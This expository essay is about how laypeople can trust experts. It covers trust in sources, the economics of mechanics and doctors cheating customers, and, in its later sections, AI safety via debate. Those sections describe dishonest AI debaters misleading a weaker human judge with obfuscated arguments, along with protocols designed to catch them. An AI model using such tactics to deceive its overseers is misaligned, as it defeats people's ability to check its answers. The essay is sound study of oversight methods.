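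Outward signs can also be useful without settling every dispute. Levy mostly discusses disputes that have lasted, and he says that if an easily read track record could end a dispute, it usually would have done so already. His examples are therefore unrepresentative of the choices laypeople face, such as choosing between two mechanics, where there is rarely an organised campaign to confuse them.

Even in public disputes, people overlook useful signs. Grundmann says that viewers of the German television debate on nitrogen oxides could have learned from Wikipedia that Köhler had never researched the subject. Levy doubts that many people need reminding to check such things, but that audience's reaction suggests that some do.

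Levy could reply that those viewers would only have been extending the trust they already had in Wikipedia and universities. Grundmann might not object, since his own method also begins with trust in science. The two philosophers therefore disagree less than they first appear to, but they still dispute whether people who start by trusting the wrong sources can come to trust reliable ones.

Some laypeople who trust the wrong sources can probably correct their mistake, because few people trust the wrong sources about everything. A man who distrusts climate scientists may still trust his doctor and the engineers who design planes. If he learns that some of the people he trusts rely on climate research, he has a reason to think again. He is much less likely to do so if his other sources have already taught him to distrust those people too. A cognitive island also has no neighbouring field from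 which he could start.

### Levy's remedy

Levy concludes that philosophers have little useful advice for individuals and should help to improve the conditions in which people decide whom to trust. He compares this to a problem in commerce, where people increasingly dealt with strangers as societies grew. Personal reputation no longer guaranteed the quality of goods or a buyer's credit, so trade associations, stock exchanges and government regulation developed to provide that assurance. Levy wants similar arrangements for knowledge, so that more reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are more prominent than charlatans. He also wants widely trusted institutions to endorse well-tested claims, but warns that governments or companies could abuse the power this would give them.

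Simpson and Handfield (2025) also favour improving these conditions, but they object to a claim they find in Levy's book *Bad Beliefs*, that it is rational to defer to supposed authorities without question. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) replies that they badly mischaracterise his view. Whoever is right about the book, unquestioning deference would be a poor basis for the remedy, because someone has to notice when a good institution goes bad.

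Someone also has to decide which institutions are good. A regulator who ranks news sources is a layperson in almost every field they cover. If she relies on outward signs, Levy's argument applies to her too, and if she starts by trusting the wrong sources, her reforms will give them a larger audience. Specialists could make the decisions in their own fields, but then someone must choose the specialists. Leaving the decisions to the public is no easier. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts. Nguyen thinks that no credential can be generally accepted on cognitive islands, because people with different moral views will rank the experts differently.

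Levy can answer part of this objection. He argues that laypeople cannot show a doubter that they trust the right sources, but they may still trust the right ones. If a society's institutions are mostly sound, its members will pick up mostly true beliefs from them, even if they never examine why. The remedy could therefore work even if no one could prove it. But it would work only if the reformers started with the right sources, and Levy offers them no way to check that they did.

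The remedy avoids this difficulty better when an institution produces results that outsiders can read. For example, a public register of surgeons' results could give patients evidence that none of them could collect alone. Patients would have to trust the people who compile it, but they would no longer have to judge surgical technique or decide which professors of surgery to believe. However, the register would have to adjust for how ill each surgeon's patients were, and patients would have to rely on experts to some extent for that adjustment.

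## The case for changing what the expert gains

A car owner who cannot tell whether his engine needs replacing may still know whether the garage would profit from replacing it. Economists base their answer to the novice/expert problem on such incentives. If an expert earns no more by cheating than by serving a customer honestly, the customer can follow the expert's advice without judging the advice itself or the expert's character or standing among other experts.

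Changing what the expert gains seems to avoid much of the difficulty that Levy raises about outward signs. A court that makes a garage pay for a failed repair mostly has to find out whether the car runs, which takes less knowledge than deciding whether the mechanic diagnosed the fault correctly. Customers also don't have to agree about which experts deserve trust. But they have to know something about prices and costs. The approach can also only prevent mistakes that experts make for money.

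### Three ways to cheat a customer

People often advise car owners to ask the mechanic to leave any replaced part in the boot. Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with this advice because it guards against two kinds of fraud. The old part is some evidence that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who can recognise a worn part can also see whether it needed replacing.

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, explain the possible frauds with the example of a car that has a leaking cooler. Sometimes a new gasket will stop the leak, and sometimes the car needs a new cooler. A dishonest mechanic has three options:

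- *undertreatment*: fit a gasket when the car needs a new cooler, so that the leak soon comes back
- *overtreatment*: fit a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough
- *overcharging*: fit a gasket and bill the customer for a cooler

Undertreatment and overtreatment waste parts and labour. At first, overcharging only moves money from the customer to the garage, but it becomes wasteful too if people put off repairs because they fear the bill.

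The customer can detect only undertreatment from the way the car runs.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer ask the reader to imagine owning the garage and wanting to cheat. Suppose customers pay only if the car works, but cannot see what the garage did to it. Whenever a gasket would fix the car, the most profitable fraud is to fit one and bill for a cooler. Fitting an unnecessary cooler would cost the garage more and bring in no extra money. Now suppose customers can check which part the garage fitted. The garage can no longer bill for a cooler it didn't fit, so it will consider fitting an unnecessary one whenever coolers are more profitable than gaskets.

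Economists study two rules that limit these frauds. *Liability* requires the seller to solve the customer's problem, which rules out undertreatment. *Verifiability* means the customer can see and prove what the seller supplied, which rules out overcharging. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which applies the same model to AI agents, notes that liability alone still permits overtreatment and overcharging, while verifiability alone permits overtreatment and undertreatment. Neither rule forbids overtreatment, so prices have to discourage it.

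### The model

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, a customer knows he has a problem but not whether it is minor or major. A cheap treatment solves only the minor problem, and an expensive treatment solves both. The seller posts a price for each treatment, and the customer sees the prices and decides whether to visit her. If he does, she finds out which problem he has, treats him and charges one of the two prices. Both know what the treatments cost her, what a solution is worth to him and how likely the major problem is.

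Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that sellers in this market will choose prices that keep them honest if three conditions hold:

- customers are alike, with the same chance of a major problem and the same value for a solution
- a customer who accepts a diagnosis must also accept treatment from the same seller
- either liability or verifiability applies, or both do

The seller will set honest prices without being forced to, because they earn her more. Customers can work out from a price list how she will behave, and they will pay more if the list gives her no reason to cheat.

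### A worked example

Dulleck and colleagues put numbers into the model for a laboratory experiment. The major problem has a probability of 0.5, and a solution to either problem is worth 10 to the customer. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and the expensive one 6. If the customer stays away, he and the seller each get 1.6. Prices must be whole numbers, and only one seller is available to him.

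Honest treatment would cost the seller 4 on average and give the customer 10, so a trade would be worth 6 in total. Without a trade they get only 3.2 between them, so both could be better off if he could trust her.

With neither rule, the seller will always provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price on her list, since nothing stops her. The customer expects this. He has an even chance of having his problem solved, which is worth 5 to him on average, and he could have 1.6 by staying away. He will therefore pay at most 3.4, or 3 if prices must be whole numbers. At a price of 3 the seller would earn 1, which is less than the 1.6 she gets without him, so there is no trade. Allowing fractional prices would not change this, because even at 3.4 she would earn only 1.4. A promise of honest treatment would not help either, because once the customer has agreed to pay, she saves 4 every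 time she gives someone with a major problem the cheap treatment.

Under liability, the customer is certain to get a solution worth 10, so he will pay up to 8.4, or 8 in whole numbers. The seller uses the cheap treatment whenever it is enough, because the expensive one would cost her 4 more without raising the bill. Her costs average 4, so she earns an average of 4 and the customer keeps 2. If she posts a price of 8 for both treatments, she gains nothing by lying about which one she used. If she also lists a lower price, she will never charge it, so customers with minor problems will technically be overcharged. But they expect to pay 8 either way, so the price works as a flat fee.

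Under verifiability, she has to charge for the treatment she provides, but she may provide the wrong one. Her choice depends on the *markup*, which is the price of a treatment minus its cost. The customer can compare the two markups and predict what she will do:

| Price list | What the seller provides | Most the customer will pay | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger markup on the expensive treatment | Always the expensive treatment | 8 | 2 |
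| Larger markup on the cheap treatment | Always the cheap treatment | 3 | 1 |
| Equal markups | The right treatment | 6 for the cheap one, 10 for the expensive one | 4 |

With equal markups, the two prices must differ by 4, because the costs do. The customer has an even chance of paying either price, so he accepts any such pair that averages 8.4 or less. The highest such pair in whole numbers is 6 and 10, which averages 8. The seller then earns 4 from either treatment, twice as much as from the best dishonest list.

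If both rules apply, a larger markup on the cheap treatment does no harm, because the seller cannot undertreat. Prices of 7 and 9, or 8 and 8, work as well as 6 and 10.

The single seller takes most of the gains in this example. Competition would pass them to customers without making the sellers dishonest. With four sellers, Dulleck and colleagues calculate that the most likely prices are 3 and 7 under verifiability and a flat 5 under liability. But competition is a poor substitute for the rules. With neither rule, trade resumes at a price of 3, because a seller can make up for the small profit on each customer by serving several. Every customer still gets the cheap treatment, and the market achieves less than a seventh of the possible gains.

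### Equal markups outside the model

At prices of 6 and 10, an expert earns the same from either treatment and so has no reason to lie about which one a customer needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see a similar arrangement in garages that set a standard time for each job and charge one hourly rate. Insurance brokers and travel agents also tend to earn similar amounts on all the products they sell. Fixed taxi fares to the airport are closer to the flat fee under liability, since a driver who gets the same fare by any route has no reason to take a detour.

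Removing an expert's reason to lie is a weaker safeguard than giving her a reason to tell the truth. The model assumes that a seller who earns the same either way will choose the right treatment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that equal markups can fail if some sellers are spiteful, because spite can then decide which treatment they choose. Liability is more robust because it rules out undertreatment, and a spiteful seller who gave a customer an unnecessary treatment for a flat fee would have to pay for it herself.

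Customers may also refuse to pay equal markups. Suppose a car needs either a new fuse or a new engine. For a garage with time to spare to have no reason to sell the wrong repair, it would have to make the same amount of profit on each. Dulleck and Kerschbamer expect most drivers to resent the expensive fuse and complain about the garage to their friends. If garages respond by keeping fuses cheap, they will still have a reason to sell engines to drivers who need only a fuse.

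This problem is smaller for a busy garage. Replacing an engine takes hours that the mechanics could have spent on other cars, so the garage can charge a much larger markup and still make only the same profit per hour as it would on them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore suggest choosing an expert with a long queue. A queue is another outward sign, but here it is evidence of the expert's incentives, whether or not it is also evidence of her skill.

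The customer also has to know the seller's costs. Prices of 6 and 10 keep the seller honest if the treatments cost 2 and 6, because she earns 4 from either one. If the expensive treatment cost 5, she would earn 5 from it and 4 from the cheap one, so she would always provide the expensive one. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hilger (2016) in which sellers have different costs and customers can't tell which seller has which. Full honesty is then impossible, because some sellers can cheat while charging the prices that would keep another seller honest.

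So the customer has to answer a question about costs instead of one about engines. That is often easier, because he can look up the price of a part. It is harder when most of the cost is the expert's own time, and the customer might then need another expert to tell him whether the prices are fair.

### When the conditions fail

Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that customers are never exactly alike. Suppose some drivers know they have neglected their cars and probably need a major repair, but the garage cannot tell which drivers they are. A garage with no competitors can then offer two deals: an honest diagnosis with high prices and equal markups, or a new engine at a bargain price with no honest diagnosis.

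Careful drivers choose the diagnosis because they expect to need only a small repair. Neglectful drivers choose a new engine, which some of them don't need, so overtreatment returns for some customers. The garage doesn't offer neglectful drivers a cheap, honest diagnosis because the careful drivers would want it too. If customers differ in how much they value a solution, undertreatment returns instead. Both problems disappear when sellers compete on price, because no seller can then keep the price of honest service far above its cost.

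The second condition, that the customer must accept treatment after the diagnosis, matters most when liability applies without verifiability. A flat fee makes customers with minor problems subsidise those with major ones. With the costs in the worked example, competition could push the fee down to the average cost of 4. A rival who treated only minor problems could then charge 3 and still make a profit. If a second diagnosis is cheap enough, customers will try this rival first. Sellers who charge 4 will get only the major problems, which cost 6 each to treat, and will have to raise their fee to 6.

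Fraud does not return in this case. The rival has no reason to exaggerate, because customers with major problems go elsewhere, and liability prevents undertreatment. The arrangement is still wasteful, because everyone with a major problem needs two diagnoses. But if a diagnosis costs a customer more than 2, the rival cannot attract anyone at a price that covers its costs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention backyard garages that specialise in minor repairs as a possible real example.

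Overcharging can return if regulation, for example, stops sellers from setting prices freely. Sellers then exaggerate some of the time, and customers sometimes reject an expensive recommendation and seek a second opinion. Neither side behaves the same way every time, because if customers always accepted, sellers would always exaggerate, and if sellers never exaggerated, nobody would pay for another diagnosis.

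Dulleck and Kerschbamer think that, with verifiability, equal markups survive even if customers can leave after the diagnosis. This is convincing when sellers compete, because prices then stay close to costs and customers gain little by looking elsewhere. It is less convincing for a single seller. In the worked example, a customer who needs the expensive treatment pays 10 for a solution worth 10, so he gains nothing by staying and would leave if he could still get 1.6 by doing so.

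To keep him, the seller would have to lower her prices to 4 and 8, which would halve her profit to 2. She could earn the same 2 by selling everyone the expensive treatment at 8. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that in later work by Fong and colleagues (2014), a single seller facing this kind of choice may overtreat or undertreat, depending on which problem is worth more to solve and how common it is.

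If the third condition fails, neither rule applies, and undertreatment and overcharging both return. Trade does not always collapse. If a solution were worth 12 instead of 10, the customer in the example would be willing to pay 4, and the seller would accept and earn 2, but would leave every major problem unsolved.

In practice, both rules tend to hold only in part. A poor repair may last for a few weeks, so liability has to cover a longer period. But cars also break down for other reasons, and a driver with a long guarantee has less reason to look after his car. In medicine, some illnesses have no adequate treatment and others respond partly by chance, so a failed treatment does not prove that the doctor did too little. A patient also cannot easily prove that he is still in pain. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) points out that a promise to pay for failures is useful only if the customer can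 prove the failure and the seller can afford to pay.

Verifiability has similar limits. Many drivers could not tell an oil filter from an air filter if a mechanic showed them one. A dental patient may not know whether he had a root canal and a crown or just the crown.

A flat fee can be dangerous if liability is weak. American health maintenance organisations provide care for a fixed price per member. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use them as an example of the liability solution, but also note complaints that they withhold expensive treatment, and that governments have sometimes relieved them of liability. In the worked example, a seller with a flat fee of 8 and no liability would earn 6 per customer by always providing the cheap treatment, but only 4 on average by giving each customer the treatment they need.

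### Separating diagnosis from treatment

Another way to change what an expert gains is to stop her selling the treatment she recommends. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) discusses this idea. Separating doctors from pharmacies is one example, but it works only if the two have no secret arrangement to share the profits.

Separating diagnosis from treatment costs little when they are distinct jobs anyway, as prescribing and dispensing drugs are. It costs much more when one is nearly a by-product of the other. A mechanic who has opened a transmission to find the fault can often repair it right away. If a rule forbade this, he would have to reassemble the transmission, and another garage would have to take it apart again. Diagnosis and treatment overlap in much surgery too.

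Even where separation is practical, it may replace one error with another. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2017), in which participants played doctors and patients. When one doctor made the recommendation and another provided the treatment, overtreatment fell by 26%, but undertreatment rose by 19%. Overall efficiency rose by only 5%, which was not statistically significant.

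### Effort and ability

The seller in the basic model finds out what is wrong at no cost to herself and never makes a mistake. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside both hidden effort and differences in ability, which they consider less specific to credence goods but no less important. Leaving out hidden effort makes equal markups look better than they are.

Suppose that a careful diagnosis takes time and effort worth 0.5 to the seller. With prices of 6 and 10, she earns 3.5 if she examines the customer and 4 if she guesses. Equal markups give her no reason to lie about what she finds, but Bester and Dahm show in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* that they fail because they also give her no reason to examine the customer.

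A flat fee works better if the seller must fix failures for free. With a fee of 8, she earns 2 if she always provides the expensive treatment, and 3 on average if she always tries the cheap one first and provides the expensive one when it fails. If she diagnoses carefully, she earns 3.5. Careful diagnosis is now the most profitable choice because she pays for her wrong guesses.

Bester and Dahm prove that a contract of this kind can always achieve the best possible outcome if customers lose nothing by waiting. But a patient with a bad knee may spend months on injections that don't work before he gets the operation he needed. He then bears part of the harm from the wrong guess, so the doctor may skip a diagnosis that was worth making.

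One remedy is to pay the doctor less when the cheap treatment fails. This gives the patient a reason to report a failure even when the treatment worked, and he may be the only one who knows whether it did.

Separating diagnosis from treatment can solve this. Suppose the patient pays one expert to diagnose and another to treat. He pays the same total for the cheap treatment whether or not he says it worked, so he gains nothing by lying. If he reports a failure, the diagnosing expert gets a smaller share and the treating expert a larger one, which gives the diagnosing expert a reason to be careful. In Bester and Dahm's model, this achieves the best possible outcome even when delay leaves the patient worse off. But it works partly because the treating expert in the model has no important decisions to make. A real surgeon who earned more when the cheap treatment failed might not take enough care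 over it.

Incompetence is harder to fix by changing how the expert is paid. With prices of 6 and 10, an honest but incompetent mechanic earns 4 from every wrong repair and may never find out that it was wrong. If he is liable and charges a flat fee, his mistakes at least cost him money, since he has to redo failed repairs and pay for any unnecessary parts. This may eventually drive him out of business, but it does not help customers recognise that he is incompetent before then.

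Honest mistakes also make good advice harder to believe. *Doing Less for More* (2025) considers a market in which some experts are honest but sometimes misdiagnose. A customer visiting a second expert may reject a recommendation for the cheap treatment because an honest expert could have missed a major problem. The customer may be sure that the expert has nothing to gain by understating the problem, but still not know how often her diagnoses are right.

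## The case for making experts argue before a weaker judge

A garage that earns the same from every repair has no reason to lie, but its customer still cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right. Courts instead let each side hire experts and rely on them to expose each other's mistakes. Economists have worked out when this helps, and some AI researchers want to train AI systems in a similar way.

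### One biased adviser

Suppose a homeowner needs to spend between 0 and 100 on a repair, and every amount is equally likely. Only her builder knows the right amount, and he wants her to spend 10 more than that. He cannot prove anything he says, and he faces no penalty for lying. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*.

If she believed his exact figures, he would add 10 to each of them. If she subtracted 10 to correct for this, he would add 20. She therefore learns nothing from exact figures, but she can believe a vaguer statement. Suppose he says only "small job" or "big job", and she spends 15 on a small job and 65 on a big one. When the right amount is 20, he wants her to spend 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so he says "small". When it is 40, he wants her to spend 50, so he says "big". He switches from "small" to "big" at 30, and 15 and 65 are the average right amounts below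 and above that point, so neither of them could do better by behaving differently.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, under standard assumptions, an adviser using cheap talk reveals only which interval the truth lies in, and he can reveal more when his interests are closer to the listener's. A builder who wanted the homeowner to overspend by only 2 could credibly distinguish five sizes of job, while one who wanted her to overspend by 25 could tell her nothing. She also has to know how biased he is to work out what "big" means.

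### Rivals who can prove facts

Experts can often present evidence, not just make claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

A single interested party may reveal everything. Suppose a house has a survey grade from A to E, and the seller can show buyers the certificate or keep quiet. A seller with an A will show it. Buyers then take silence to mean B or worse, so a seller with a B does better by showing it too, and so on down to E. Onuchic makes the general point that a sceptical buyer treats silence as a bad sign. This works only if buyers know that the certificate exists and which grades a seller would want to hide.

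Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the popular belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They find that a judge who understands the parties' motives and knows enough about the subject may not need competition, and that competition is not generally enough for a judge who lacks these advantages. For example, if two companies sell versions of the same drug, neither gains by mentioning a side effect they share, so a trusting patient could listen to both without hearing about it.

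Competition helps an unsophisticated judge much more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Any fact that hurts one party then helps the other, who will disclose it. The judge no longer has to guess what someone might be hiding, but she still has to recognise a proof. A layperson can easily do this with a survey certificate, but may not know whether a clinical trial was sound.

### Paying people to look for evidence

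Someone often has to go looking for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why paying two partisans to look for it can be better than paying one neutral investigator.

Suppose a regulator can raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. Looking for evidence in favour of either change costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If evidence for both changes turns up, it cancels out and the limit stays the same. The regulator cannot see how hard anyone has looked, and she can base payments only on her decision.

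If she pays one investigator whenever the limit changes, he will stop once he has found evidence for one side, because evidence for the other side would cost him his bonus. Paying him when the limit stays the same is worse, since he can earn that by doing nothing. She can instead promise one advocate a bonus if the limit goes up and another a bonus if it goes down. Each advocate gets the bonus when they find evidence and their opponent does not, which happens a quarter of the time if both search. A bonus slightly above 4 is therefore enough to make searching worthwhile for both.

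The argument works only if the regulator cannot reward each piece of evidence separately. If she could, one investigator would be enough. Advocates also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their own side, so the regulator needs opponents who are about equally good at searching, and she has to weigh their evidence correctly.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training AI systems on a contest of this kind:

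1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information.
4. Each system's gain is the other's loss, and training strengthens whatever wins.

In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither system thinks it can change the judge's mind again.

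This differs from a trial in two ways. First, each system chooses the answer it defends, so both may give the same one. Second, a debater wins by refuting just one of its opponent's points, even if the opponent made several. This rule keeps debates short because the debaters follow one line of argument to its most important point and ignore other relevant points.

Irving and colleagues' hopes depend on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. The researchers say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

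A judge of a debate between AI systems can have better grounds than Goldman's dialectical superiority would give her, because the debate is supposed to continue until it reaches a statement she can assess for herself.

### Checking one leaf of the tree

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice says there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. The rules make her split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and Alice has to split that one too.

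| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

Alice has now committed to the claim that 9 is prime. The judge knows that 9 is 3 times 3, so Bob wins. The possible splits form a tree with 16 leaves, and the judge has examined one of them. Besides that, she only had to check that each pair of counts added up to the previous count. With a billion numbers, she would follow about 30 splits and still test only one number at the end. If Alice had said six, she could have given true counts at every split, and Bob would have had no false claim to attack.

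Irving and colleagues generalise this with the help of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. They model the judge as a procedure H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On her own, the judge can answer only questions that H can solve. With one adviser, she can settle any question whose answer she can check once she sees it, a class called NP. With two debaters, Alice wins under perfect play if she has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on, with H ruling in her favour at the end:

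∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, formulas of this form cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge need not read the whole debate, and that the number of bits she has to inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the length of the question.

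Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and the results rest on strong assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge is always right about the final statement. That statement must also be about something she can see. Irving and colleagues note that two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

### Obfuscated arguments

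Bob caught Alice because he could count the primes in each half. If he had known only that the total was wrong, he would have had to guess which half to pick.

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that they ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions. They had stopped several other dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters used words ambiguously and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The solution for AI systems, which isn't possible with human witnesses, was to save a copy of the debater when it made a statement. The opponent can question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate went on and so cannot adjust its answers to fit.

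They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which ones. A dishonest debater builds one by picking a claim that would support his answer and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. He defends that claim with another of the same kind, and so on, until he is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

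Barnes and Christiano illustrate the difficulty with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers built to be very hard to factor. A quick test shows that it has prime factors, without revealing them. A dishonest debater says that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. His honest opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but she can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors lie. If she guesses, the debate moves to a smaller range and she has to guess again.

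A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a sound argument, claiming that there must be a mistake among its thousand steps though he cannot say where. In both cases the judge hears one debater vouch for a long argument and the other insist that it contains a hidden flaw, and almost any step she checks will be correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably explain why a mistake in her short proof would be easier to find than a factor. They could not find a similar answer for the physics questions. The judge could not simply favour short arguments either. When they wrote out honest arguments in steps that a layperson could follow, two of the arguments had around 30 steps with less than half of the tree complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

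Human experts also face the underlying difficulty. A physicist may know the answer through concepts and intuitions she built up over years. The argument she gives a layperson cannot rely on them, so it may be much longer than her own reasoning and have little in common with it. She may be no better than anyone else at finding a flaw in such an argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument that is either short enough for a random search to find a flaw, if there is one, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

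### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to give up on zooming in. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which an honest system can win with a polynomial amount of computing, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every part of the code works.

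*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the zooming but changes Bob's job. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns points in proportion to his error. In the early rounds, that error is measured as the gap between his estimate and what his estimates for the next set of subclaims imply. In the last round, it is the gap between his estimate and a human judgement.

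Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims of which one is false, and neither system knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point. She gains almost nothing, because she would have to know which subclaim was false to show that Bob had misjudged it.

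But Bob could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. If the conclusion needs all ten, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He would then be completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so an honest Alice would earn too little for exposing him.

The protocol therefore protects Alice only if her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most a small amount ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times ε. The argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10. Suppose instead that Alice claims most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to switch sides to overturn the majority, so this argument has a ρ of 4 however many studies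 there are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can do well against any Bob if she has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. (They redefined stability in a July 2026 revision to correct an error in the first version of the theorem.) They also prove that a dishonest Alice loses on average to some Bob who uses moderately more computing than she does, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are sound, because it has no way to distinguish the sound ones, and a correct answer supported only by unstable arguments will lose.

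The guarantee against lies has limits. It holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to a particular one. The bound on Bob's effort grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, and with ten subclaims, it includes a factor of about a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him.

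### Catching a lie by random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes several of these weaknesses with a simpler protocol. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims, but now she states which ones are true. Bob works out ρ, the sensitivity of her argument to mistakes. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters to the conclusion, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. A human judges the last subclaim.

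Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when most do not. She must be lying about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single lie could have created her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object to this argument without checking any of them.

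With a limit of 4 and three levels of subclaims, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice if she lies. About 300 debates would give a 99% chance of catching her, whereas the full tree, with 99 subclaims at each step, has 970,299 leaves. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer human judgements on such arguments if it treats the human as a *black box*, meaning that it uses the human's judgements but no information about how the human reaches them.

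The result depends more on how an argument is structured than on rivalry between the experts. Bob has to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers, but he does not need to know which papers are wrong. He is more like an auditor who samples receipts than an expert witness. The result does not cover arguments in which every step is essential, such as long mathematical proofs, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check those.

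If debate works mainly because the argument is robust, the judge may not need a second expert. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. They show that a single untrusted system can convince a much weaker checker when the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements behind it. The number of judgements the checker needs then depends mainly on how small that fraction is. Debate still has an advantage for open-ended questions, because debaters can break up a question as they go, while this method requires everyone to fix the whole computation in advance.

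### The judge's own mistakes

In all these protocols, the judge has to accept that the conclusion follows from the subclaims. A doctor might object, for example, that the best trial of a drug should outweigh a majority of weaker ones. Alice and Bob can then settle what most papers say, but not whether the drug works.

The judge also has to be right about the final statement. Irving and colleagues worry that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a debate may depend on a premise that both AI systems accept and the judge does not. They are more hopeful about unfamiliar subjects. If the systems agree on three statements about "functors" and dispute whether a fourth follows, a judge who doesn't know what a functor is may still be able to check the logic.

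Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal theories of debate define what is correct by human judgement. A mistake that the judge would always make then counts as the truth. Zhang and colleagues instead study a person who questions a single AI system and sometimes gets a check wrong. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If the person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time and one failed check is enough to reject the claim, the guaranteed minimum chance that a true claim survives falls to about 60% after ten checks and 36% after twenty, even if the AI system answers every question well.

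The judge must also be willing to check the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that adding a critic helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judges at spotting wrong answers and the judges tested its objections instead of accepting them on trust.

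## The case for keeping some ability to check

Outward signs, incentives and debate are all meant to spare a layperson from judging an expert's work directly. The fifth answer is that she still has to judge some of it, so she should learn enough to check part of the work herself.

### A client who cannot recognise good work

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) applies this to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers hope that AI will do most of this work. Wentworth starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that the task is possible "in principle".

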